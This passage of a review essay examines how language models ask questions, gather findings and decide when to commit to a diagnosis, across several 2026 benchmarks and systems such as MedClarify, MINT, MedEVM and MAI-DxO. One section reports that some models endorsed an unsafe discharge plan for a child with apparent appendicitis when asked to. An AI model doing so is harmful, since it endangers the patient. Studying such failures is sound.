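Ling tried to rule out phrasing as the cause of the gap by offering a menu of 103 things to ask about, with the results hidden. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with both the menu and free-text requests, so Ling concludes that phrasing doesn't explain the gap. However, the menu is a weak control because its items went through the same matching program and produced even more repeated facts. On a separate set of 50 cases, four models all did better with the menu, by 2 to 12 points, so phrasing probably matters somewhat.

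The 40-point gap isn't typical of other models or cases either. On 59 cases that four models had in common, the gap after three steps was 23.7 points for GLM 5.2, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 18.6 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap could be due to chance.

### Why hindsight is an unfair ceiling

No doctor or model could reach the hindsight score by asking better questions alone, because the hindsight condition removes the main difficulty by giving the model the list of available facts and every result. In the chest pain example, someone who already knows that the finding is present would naturally pick it, but someone deciding whether to ask about it has an 81% chance of hearing that it is absent and may sensibly start with something else.

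The model can also work out the diagnosis from the full record and then choose facts that support it. Withholding the reference diagnosis doesn't prevent this, especially since Ling kept only cases the model could solve from the full record. For a man with a two-month cough, the fact it ranked highest was that a tissue sample contained structures characteristic of the fungus that causes Valley fever. A doctor wouldn't start with a biopsy for a cough. Human reviewers of 100 cases judged that the top six facts almost never revealed the diagnosis, but this one nearly does.

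Ling says that hindsight isn't an achievable strategy and that nobody knows how much of the gap better questioning could close. A fairer comparison would give doctors the same opening complaint and the same number of requests. One could also calculate the best expected gain from the information available at each step, but that would require reliable probabilities for every possible answer.

### What happens when the evidence arrives

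Ling followed the diagnosis from each request to the next. Of 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (90.8%) also ended with one. These include 300 steps in which the request produced nothing new, and the diagnosis stayed wrong in all of them. In the other 330 steps, the request produced a new fact, and the model corrected itself in 58 (18%).

The model corrected its diagnosis much more often when it received a better fact. It did so in 23 of 38 steps when the new fact was the one it ranked first in hindsight, but in only 10 of 68 when the fact ranked fourth to sixth. Each diagnosis came from a fresh run that didn't include the previous answer, so seeing that answer can't have caused the model to repeat it. Wrong diagnoses therefore persisted mostly because evidence was missing or weak.

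To test this directly, Ling took wrong diagnoses and added a fact that the model had failed to obtain. In 114 cases that were wrong after three requests, adding the top-ranked missing fact corrected 19 (16.7%), while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 6 (5.3%). The effect was much larger in a later experiment on 33 cases. The top-ranked fact corrected 39% to 48% of the diagnoses, depending on when Ling inserted it, while the third-ranked fact corrected 12% to 24% and the comparison fact corrected 3% to 9%.

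The difference between the two experiments is hard to explain. The small sample doesn't fully explain it, because in a wider set of 95 cases from the later experiment, adding the top-ranked fact after three requests corrected 47% of them. The later experiment may also have differed because it used only cases with at least 12 facts to find. Both experiments show that a single missed fact can cause a wrong diagnosis, but the share of cases where it does could be anywhere from a sixth to a half.

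Ling also asked the model to divide its probability among a fixed list of candidates at each stage. The first three hindsight facts raised the probability of the reference diagnosis by 30 percentage points on average and lowered entropy by 0.44 bits. The model's own first three requests raised that probability by 7.5 points and had no clear effect on entropy.

Falling entropy doesn't show that a model is getting closer to the right answer. Ling therefore also measured what the paper calls truth-directed gain:

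Truth-directed gain = log₂ (probability of the reference diagnosis after the evidence / probability before)

Suppose the chest pain patient has an embolism. If the finding is present, entropy rises by 0.37 bits, but the probability of embolism rises from 0.10 to 0.42, a truth-directed gain of about 2.1 bits. Ling calls this "productive broadening". One in five embolism patients lacks the finding. For them, entropy falls by 0.28 bits and the probability of embolism drops to 0.02, a truth-directed loss of about 2 bits. The model would then be more confident but further from the truth, even though it had reasoned correctly.

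Truth-directed gain is useful for grading, but a model can't use it to choose a question because calculating it requires the answer. The underlying probabilities were also noisy. When Ling repeated the exercise with identical evidence, the top candidate changed 38% to 53% of the time, so the averages are more reliable than any single case.

### Too few requests in the haematology cases

The blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues suggests the same in a setting where patients need many tests. Over its three rounds, 58.8% of the models' requests produced information, 17.2% were invalid, 15.2% asked for results that weren't available yet, and 8.8% returned only a pointer to a similar item.

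The models averaged 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results became available. Those results determine the exact type of leukaemia or lymphoma and often the treatment.

Models that obtained more of the information had higher overall scores (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that requesting more would raise a given model's score, because a stronger model may both request more information and have more medical knowledge. GLM 4.7 averaged 5.6 requests per round and scored 50%, while GPT-5 Mini averaged 4.6 and scored 61%. Settling the question would require making the same model request more items and checking whether its score improved. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep requesting information, it mostly added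 wrong diagnoses.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, 40.2%. Averaged over all models, the score was 66.6% for the diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential. Every model scored lowest on the differential, although Braitsch and colleagues note that it is also the most subjective part to grade. A weak differential may lead to poor requests, because a model that leaves a second type of leukaemia off its list has no reason to order the test that would tell the two apart.

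In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 found errors in only 8.8% of the written reasoning it reviewed. The rate ranged from 1.7% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The paper lists satisfaction of search, premature closure and anchoring as the most common types of error, and classifies all three as cognitive biases. But it also reports that process errors, such as invented findings, outnumbered cognitive biases, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking.

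These counts leave out incomplete workup, the most important failure according to the study. A model can reason well about the results it has and never mention the test it didn't order. About 91% of the written reasoning scored at least 6 out of 10 on the R-IDEA scale, a level earlier researchers had proposed as high quality, but overall accuracy averaged 56%.

Two of the published excerpts show how omitting a test can lead to a missed diagnosis. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any blood tests and missed an acute leukaemia. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that a man with a dark lump on his ankle had HIV because he was taking two drugs that prevent infections, although doctors also give those drugs after cancer treatment. It settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The man had relapsed lymphoma and was HIV-negative, so an HIV test would have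 exposed the mistake.

### Systems that calculate which question to ask

Some systems choose the question in a separate step. Microsoft's diagnostic system assigns the choice to one of its simulated experts, while *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score for each possible question.

At every turn, MedClarify has a language model list five candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each. The model then writes several questions that could each count against the leading candidate and in favour of one rival, plus a question meant to uncover diseases not yet on the list. For each question, it produces one new list assuming the answer is "yes" and another assuming it is "no". MedClarify asks the question with the highest score, revises its probabilities with a form of Bayes' rule and repeats the process for up to ten turns.

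Information gain makes up half of the score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers would lead to different branches of medicine, such as cardiology and gastroenterology. The last 15% favours questions that leave several candidates possible.

Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases in which the model initially received only the patient's basic details and main symptom. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than when the same model asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 26.9 points higher than when it answered without asking anything. The larger gain mostly reflects the benefit of having any additional information.

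| Source of cases | Ordinary questions | MedClarify | Full record, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* image cases, text only | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

MedClarify came close to the model's accuracy with the full record, so the main limit here was the model's ability to make the diagnosis, whereas the model could already solve all of Ling's cases. MedClarify's simulated patient is also a language model that can understand a question however it is phrased, which probably makes it easier to get a useful answer than from Ling's matching program.

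In one example, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest. The ordinary questioner asked about breathlessness, pulses, leg swelling and pain in the arm or jaw, then diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. Its questions covered several of the most dangerous causes of chest pain but missed pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, which lies below the diaphragm. MedClarify also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

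The 5.7 points can't all be credited to better questions, because MedClarify also revises its probabilities differently from the ordinary questioner. The gain may also be smaller with stronger models. On the MediQ cases, GPT-5.1 improved by only 2.3 points, from 48.1% to 50.4%.

The information gain formula in the paper also wrongly gives "yes" and "no" equal weight instead of weighting them by how likely they are. For the chest pain finding, this gives 1.16 − (0.5 × 1.53 + 0.5 × 0.88), or about −0.05 bits, although the true expected gain is 0.16. The formula would penalise a useful question because its less likely answer increases uncertainty. The other parts of the score could make up for this, but doctors need to ask about findings that are usually absent and important when present.

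Another method, REFINE, has separate model roles summarise the evidence, propose a diagnosis and check it as the interview goes on. Ling tested it on 200 cases with DeepSeek V3.2 and up to 16 turns. Compared with the standard approach, REFINE raised accuracy from 23.5% to 38.0% and the share of relevant facts found from 28% to 46%. Better questioning is possible, but REFINE also collected nearly four more facts per case, so the comparison doesn't show that its individual questions were better.

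MedClarify's score doesn't include the cost of a test or the danger of missing a disease. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether its questions were safe or appropriate, and their simulated patients gave much clearer answers than real ones do. The score could account for danger by rating each question on how much its answers could improve the treatment decision, as in the scan example. This would require estimates of benefit and harm for every candidate, and more trustworthy probabilities than models usually give.

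## Deciding when the evidence is enough to commit

Every further question or test delays the diagnosis, so a clinician or a model eventually has to stop and commit to an answer. Committing early risks a wrong diagnosis, while continuing to investigate costs money and can let the patient get worse. The right moment to stop depends on how these risks and drawbacks compare.

Let L₀ be the expected harm from the best answer available now. Let L₁ be the expected harm from the best answer after one more finding, averaged over the possible results, and let c be the cost of waiting for that finding. Waiting is worthwhile when:

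L₀ − L₁ > c

In the chest pain example, a clinician who commits to reflux at the start is right 70% of the time. Asking about the new finding first, and switching to embolism if it is present, raises that to only 71%. The question is worth asking mainly because a missed embolism is so dangerous.

The rule accounts for only the next finding, so it can stop too soon when two findings together would settle the diagnosis but neither would alone. It also treats diagnosis and treatment as one decision, though they are often separate.

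The studies below mostly leave out the harm of delay, because no patient gets worse while the model waits. They can show whether a model detects missing evidence, but not how well it balances the risk of committing too early against the risk of waiting too long.

### Answering before the evidence is in

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models on MINT, a sequential test built from 1,035 multiple-choice cases. In one version, the model first receives the question and its options, with an instruction not to answer until it has enough information. The case then arrives in pieces, over about nine steps on average, and the model can answer at any step and change its answer later. In the other version, the same pieces arrive in the same order, but the question comes last.

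More than 55% of first answers came within the first two steps. The paper gives this figure while discussing a chart of GPT-5-mini, so it may describe that model rather than all 11. Some models answered before they had any information about the patient. Given only the question and the options, Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of the cases, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

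The table shows accuracy on the 600 MedQA cases.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Never answered (question first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 0.2% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
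| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 50.3% |

Across all models and case sources, accuracy was 20.1 points higher when the question came last than for first answers, and only 4.1 points below the score on the whole case. Fang and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from rushing rather than from a lack of diagnostic ability. But a large gap is to be expected, because the model has received only part of the case when it first answers and all of it when the question comes last.

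Comparing the final answers in the two versions is fairer, because both come after all the evidence. GPT-5-mini's final answers were practically the same in both versions, so its early answers did no lasting harm in a test that let it revise them. Med42-70B did 11 points worse when the question came first, which suggests that it kept some of its early guesses.

Claude had the opposite problem and waited too long to answer. The accuracy figures evidently cover only the cases a model answered, since Claude's 93.2% accuracy and its 21.7% of unanswered cases add up to more than 100%. If an unanswered case counts as a failure, Claude got about 73% right with the question first and 89% with the question last. Withholding the question therefore helped Claude as well as the models that rushed, but it did so by taking away their decision about when to answer. Fang and colleagues describe it as an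 experimental control rather than a way to run a real consultation.

The laboratory results were also moved to different places in ten-step cases. When they came at step 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as they arrived 75.0% of the time. This fell to 13.9% at step 5 and 8.3% at step 10. Part of that fall is automatic, because the model had often answered before a late result arrived. The sample may also be small, since the percentages fit just 36 cases.

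Answering as soon as a laboratory result arrives can be reasonable, since the result may be the finding that distinguishes the correct diagnosis from the others. When the results came at step 2, GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 88.0% of cases of diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and in 45.5% of other cases. Early results didn't make its first answers less accurate overall. Across all 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, its first answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones.

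According to the paper's abstract, early laboratory results can cut accuracy by up to 23.3%. But that number matches the accuracy gap between Claude's first answers and its question-last answers when the results came late in both versions, so it seems to measure the effect of the question's position rather than that of the results.

### Why wrong answers get corrected in one test and persist in another

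On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to the right one 20.0% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Fang and colleagues report a ratio of 10.6 to 1 for commercial models and take it as a sign that models can correct themselves if they don't commit too soon.

Extra evidence should produce much of this. The percentage of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the percentage that go from right to wrong, has to equal the rise in accuracy from the first answer to the last, here 18.3 points. Any model that is more accurate with a whole case than with part of one will therefore correct more answers than it spoils. If GPT-5-mini's first and last answers were unrelated, but its accuracy at each point were the same, it would go from wrong to right in 22% of cases and from right to wrong in 4%, a ratio of more than 5 to 1 without any self-correction.

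The better evidence is that GPT-5-mini's final answers scored within a point of what it scored when given the whole case, so its first answers hardly affected its final score. This wasn't true of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, which changed 16.0% of its MedQA answers from right to wrong and 9.6% from wrong to right.

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, where the model had to gather its own evidence, 90.8% of the steps that began with a wrong diagnosis also ended with one. This seems to show the reverse of the MINT figures, but it counts steps, while the MINT figures count whole cases. By the end of the case, GPT-5-mini had corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers (20.0 out of 23.5). A model that corrects itself in only 9.2% of steps would still correct 54% of its wrong diagnoses over eight steps (1 − 0.908⁸).

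Much of the remaining difference between the two results comes from how much new evidence the models received. Nearly half of Ling's steps brought no new fact, whereas every step in MINT brings one. When Ling's model obtained a new fact, it corrected a wrong diagnosis 18% of the time. At that rate, it would correct 80% of wrong diagnoses over eight new facts. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the chance of correction is constant and that a corrected diagnosis stays corrected, and because the models and cases differ, but it shows that the two results are compatible. MINT also guarantees that the deciding finding will eventually arrive, whereas in many cases Ling's model never asked for it.

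More evidence wouldn't fix every error. *CDEG* (2026) includes an audit of 117 wrong diagnoses made by an AI agent. In 50.4% of them the agent had not obtained the decisive evidence, and in another 37.6% it had the evidence but underused it. A model can also stop at a diagnosis that is correct but not specific enough. In one of the blood cancer cases from Braitsch and colleagues, a model repeated its general diagnosis of lymphoma in the last round without using the genetic results that would have identified the type.

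### Measuring against a sufficiency point

MINT shows when models answer, but not when they should have. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets a reference point for this in each of 1,050 published case reports. Its test, MedEVM, gives a model ten candidate diagnoses and then an average of 26 findings, one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or submits a final diagnosis.

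The sufficiency point is the first step at which the evidence fits only one of the ten candidates. If Cₜ is the set of candidates still compatible with the first t findings and d is the reference diagnosis, the sufficiency point is:

t* = the smallest t for which Cₜ = {d}

Submitting a diagnosis before t* is premature, even if the diagnosis is right. The opposite error is delay, which the model makes at every step from t* onwards that it waits. A wrong diagnosis after t* is a diagnostic error but not a timing error.

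Feng and colleagues tested nine models and reran seven of them in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each decision. The table shows when five of the nine submitted a diagnosis.

| Model | Before t* | At t* | After t* | Never | Before t*, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 99.6% |
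| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% | not tested |

Larger and newer models rushed less often, but several of them failed to answer instead. The most striking example is Claude Opus 4.8, which never answered in 59.8% of cases in a later experiment by Feng and colleagues, though about 85% of the diagnoses it did submit were right. Claude Opus 4.8 had also helped to set the sufficiency points, so it could evidently identify when the evidence was enough if it had the whole sequence of findings. It often failed to answer at that point when the findings came one by one.

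Seeing a long run of their own decisions to wait may encourage models to keep waiting. On 200 of the cases, the researchers let models see all the findings but only their own last two actions. The share of cases DeepSeek left unanswered fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, but its accuracy over all 200 rose by just 4 points, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

Thinking mode made all seven models submit diagnoses early, in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. The accuracy of submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5% for DeepSeek and from 72.9% to 36.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. The models' confidence also became less predictive of whether they were right. Feng and colleagues don't establish why, but reasoning at length about ten options may convince a model that one of them is right. All seven models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so other models may behave differently.

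The exact rates may not be reliable, because Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiment and 49.6% in the later one, apparently with the same cases and no added controls. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether early answers cause errors, the researchers reran the cases in which each model had submitted too soon. They replaced every submission before the sufficiency point with a wait, removed the submission from the conversation, and let the model decide freely from that point. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, though 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases went from right to wrong or unanswered.

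The benefit over the whole benchmark depended on how often a model had answered too early, and ranged from 5.3 points for the two Kimi models to 44.9 for Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence that answering early reduced the models' accuracy. It doesn't show that the sufficiency point is the best time to stop, because the experiment didn't include a version that blocked answers until the last finding. Nobody could use the method with a real patient, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be enough.

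### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

Three models set the sufficiency points in MedEVM, and Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three chose the same step. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and accepted 94.0% by majority vote. Their own choices typically varied by about one step. Even with a margin of two steps either way, early submissions in thinking mode made up at least 85.5% of cases, so small annotation errors don't explain that result.

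The fixed options are a bigger limitation. GPT-5.4 wrote the nine wrong candidates for each case and had to choose ones that the full evidence could rule out. A different nine could move the sufficiency point, and a doctor doesn't get such a list. On average the point comes at the 21st of 26 findings, and a doctor might reasonably have started treatment well before then.

The models' instructions are also slightly inconsistent. They tell a model to answer once the evidence rules out every other candidate, but also once the model can exclude the others "with adequate confidence". A model that submits at 90% confidence follows the second instruction but may break the first.

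Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, had doctors judge when the evidence was sufficient instead. Two psychiatrists read 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections, such as symptoms, history and examination. They recorded whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, the earliest section at which it did. They agreed on whether the note supported a diagnosis for 90.4% of the notes. When both thought it did, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time.

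When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, the models made the large majority of their diagnoses before the point at which the psychiatrists judged the evidence sufficient. After the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists would have wanted it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than a tenth. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than those made at the right time. Models therefore also diagnose too early by this human standard, though partly because the prompt asked them for a diagnosis.

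### Reordered and misleading evidence

If a model answers before it has received all the findings, their order determines which ones it has to work with. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the sufficiency point and left everything after it unchanged. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. These changes include cases where a model answered with one order but not with the other.

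Most of that difference probably arises because the models had different evidence when they answered, rather than because they anchored on early findings. When a model answers after ten findings, shuffling the order changes which ten it has received. In the comparisons where the model had not yet answered by the sufficiency point in either order, it had the same evidence at that point both times, and the outcomes differed much less often, in 3.6% to 20.6% of comparisons. The probabilities it gave the ten candidates were also very similar, with an average divergence between 0.009 and 0.044 on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69. These comparisons include only runs in which the model waited longer to answer, so the result may not hold for the rest.

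Some instability has non-medical causes. Changing which letter stood for which diagnosis altered 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. The models' next response also often depended on whether the researchers had just repeated an old finding or added a remark such as "The weather is sunny today."

For 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that supported one particular wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. In one case, X-ray dye had passed from a woman's fallopian tube into her bowel, which showed an abnormal connection between the two. The added finding, an inflamed cervix, supported a diagnosis of chronic cervicitis instead.

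When the finding came early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than the weak one did, and it reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 points. The immediate rise isn't an error, because a model should initially respond to stronger evidence. It is more worrying that the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points more probable with the strong version after all the original evidence had arrived. Even when the finding came after the sufficiency point, the strong version made models rank the correct diagnosis first less often, by 3.9 to 17.9 points.

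Part of this effect may come from the format, which again treats the diagnoses as mutually exclusive, although a woman can have both conditions.

### When the right answer is missing

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure more broadly, as committing to an answer or advice when the safer response is to ask, abstain, refuse or send the patient for urgent care. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and mixed these with 250 intact ones. The instructions allowed the model to abstain if no option was appropriate.

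The table shows how often each model committed when it shouldn't have, with the ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt. The last two columns come from open-ended questions.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
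| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Results on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, were similar, with a range of 53% to 82% before the safety prompt.

The altered MedQA questions remove the correct option but keep all the findings, so they test whether a model rejects a bad list rather than whether it waits for more evidence. A model may reach the correct diagnosis, fail to find it among the options and pick the nearest one, as a student might who expects every exam question to have an answer. To test how a model handles missing evidence, one would keep every option and delete the deciding finding.

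Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that giving models an explicit option to abstain made them abstain far more often than altering the question did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

The HealthBench results come closer to showing what models do when evidence is missing. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and Handler and colleagues used 861 of them. On average, the models committed inappropriately in 30% of these conversations. But 250 of the conversations contained enough information to answer directly, so the rate among the other 611 was probably about 42%.

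Models did worst when details were missing but nothing sounded dangerous. In those conversations, they answered without asking for more details 73% to 96% of the time. When the missing details might have pointed to an emergency, they failed to urge suitable care 5% to 36% of the time. This pattern makes sense if waiting has significant drawbacks and the danger is low, and it may be partly due to the instruction in the ordinary prompt to give a "clear, direct" answer.

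The study counts some responses as premature closure even though they leave the differential open. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no further context, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes, interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. The study counts this response as premature closure on the grounds that the model should have put medical evaluation first.

Physicians wrote the 191 adversarial requests to lure models into unsafe answers, so they mostly test whether a model resists an unsafe request rather than when it commits to a diagnosis. In one, the user described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude endorsed the plan, sometimes even while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

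GPT-5.4 judged the open-ended answers in the main results, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 judged them too, and the two models agreed fairly well on which answers counted as premature closure (kappa = 0.685).

### What it costs to make models hold back

For the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt required a model to abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was correct, on the grounds that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". This is true in an exam where the correct answer may be missing, but not when a patient needs treatment within the hour.

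For four of the five models, the prompt cut wrong commitments by about 18 points on average and lowered accuracy on intact questions by about 1 point. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones. Whether the prompt helps overall also depends on how often the right answer is missing, which in this test was half the time. If it were missing from only one question in twenty, the prompt would prevent about as many right answers as wrong ones in those four models.

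Holding back had a greater downside in the psychiatric notes. Presacan and colleagues told the models to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to ask or abstain. Early diagnoses fell substantially, but many cases ended with no diagnosis. When the models had the complete note and permission to abstain, most still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral 3.1 abstained more often on those notes, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient ones. The psychiatrists judged only about a tenth of the notes insufficient, so a model that abstains freely will mostly do so on notes that support a diagnosis.

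Abstaining can mean asking for more information or handing the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models these as separate choices. They used 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations. In 137 of them, the models did not all make the same choice.

Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still did so in 50% when it had all the evidence and there was nothing left to ask. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis for 92% of the patients both with three quarters of the evidence and with all of it. The researchers had no reference for the right choice in each situation, so these figures show how much the models' thresholds differed, but not which was best.

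Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen's questions helped. In 105 situations, it received either the finding it had requested or a random one from the same patient's record. It then committed to a diagnosis 67.6% of the time with the requested finding and 57.1% with the random one. Of the diagnoses it committed to, 64.8% were right with the requested finding and 66.7% with the random one. The difference in how often it committed may be due to chance, and there is no sign that the requested finding made those diagnoses more reliable.

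They then compared this setup with one in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Being able to ask and defer reduced its correct diagnoses by 13.5 percentage points and its wrong ones by 1.0, and the drop in wrong diagnoses could easily be chance. If both figures are accurate, the option to ask and defer is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does more than about 15 times as much harm as leaving a case for someone else to decide. A missed embolism might do that much harm, but a wrong diagnosis in a case of reflux almost certainly wouldn't.

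## Methods that make a model keep and test alternatives

Telling a model to hold back mostly replaces wrong answers with missing ones. The three systems in this section change the diagnostic procedure instead. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one model play several doctors who debate the next step. EVD-Harness checks the evidence for a diagnosis before submitting it, and ECR-Agent counts the findings expected from a candidate diagnosis that are missing from the case. Each system changes several things at once, so a better score doesn't show that keeping alternatives open caused the improvement.

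### MAI-DxO: five doctors played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft preprint (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the first version of MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

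After a debate, MAI-DxO's panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. The model uses its own judgement to choose, whereas MedClarify calculates a score for each possible question.

One published transcript shows the list changing. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. The panel ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that can scar organs) above Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of certain immune cells) and lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper.

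The blood IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. It then ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, and both results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. The model kept IgG4-related disease on the list rather than treating the blood result as proof against it. But a list of three leaves out most candidates, and a missing one can return only if the model generates it again.

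### How SDBench tests it

Nori and colleagues built SDBench, a sequential benchmark, from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* conference cases. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or submit one final diagnosis.

Another model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" gave away which requests were off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. Made-up results could still be cleaner than real ones. In the transcript above, the gatekeeper made up the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays.

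A judge model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the reference diagnosis. The benchmark also estimates cost, at $300 per visit regardless of the number of questions, plus a US health system's price for each medical test.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
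|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians, all generalists, worked only on the 56 newest cases.

Compared with o3 alone, MAI-DxO mainly saved money. The budget version solved about four more of the 304 cases and cut the estimated cost by 69%. Even without a budget, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, though the saving was. Combining several panels raised accuracy significantly, but the patient would have to undergo every test that any panel ordered. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the system than o3 did.

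It is hard to attribute the saving to the debate. The prompt for o3 alone included nothing about cost and contained the instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests", so simply adding an instruction to avoid unnecessary tests might have saved much of the same amount. Under the pricing used, a model can also save money by asking about earlier scans. In the transcript, the panel asked the patient whether she had had any imaging and received detailed CT and MRI findings, apparently for no more than the price of a visit.

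### Does the challenger matter?

Nori and colleagues read cases where MAI-DxO disagreed with o3 used alone. They report that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression. The preprint includes no experiment that removes Dr. Challenger or any other single role.

In the main example for MAI-DxO, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used on its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of a poison taken in hospital, so the case is better evidence for a broad first list than for a devil's advocate.

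Measuring the challenger's effect would mean running the same panel with and without that role, under the same limits on questions and tests. It would also mean counting how often the challenger led the panel to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it led the panel to abandon a correct one.

### The October 2026 results

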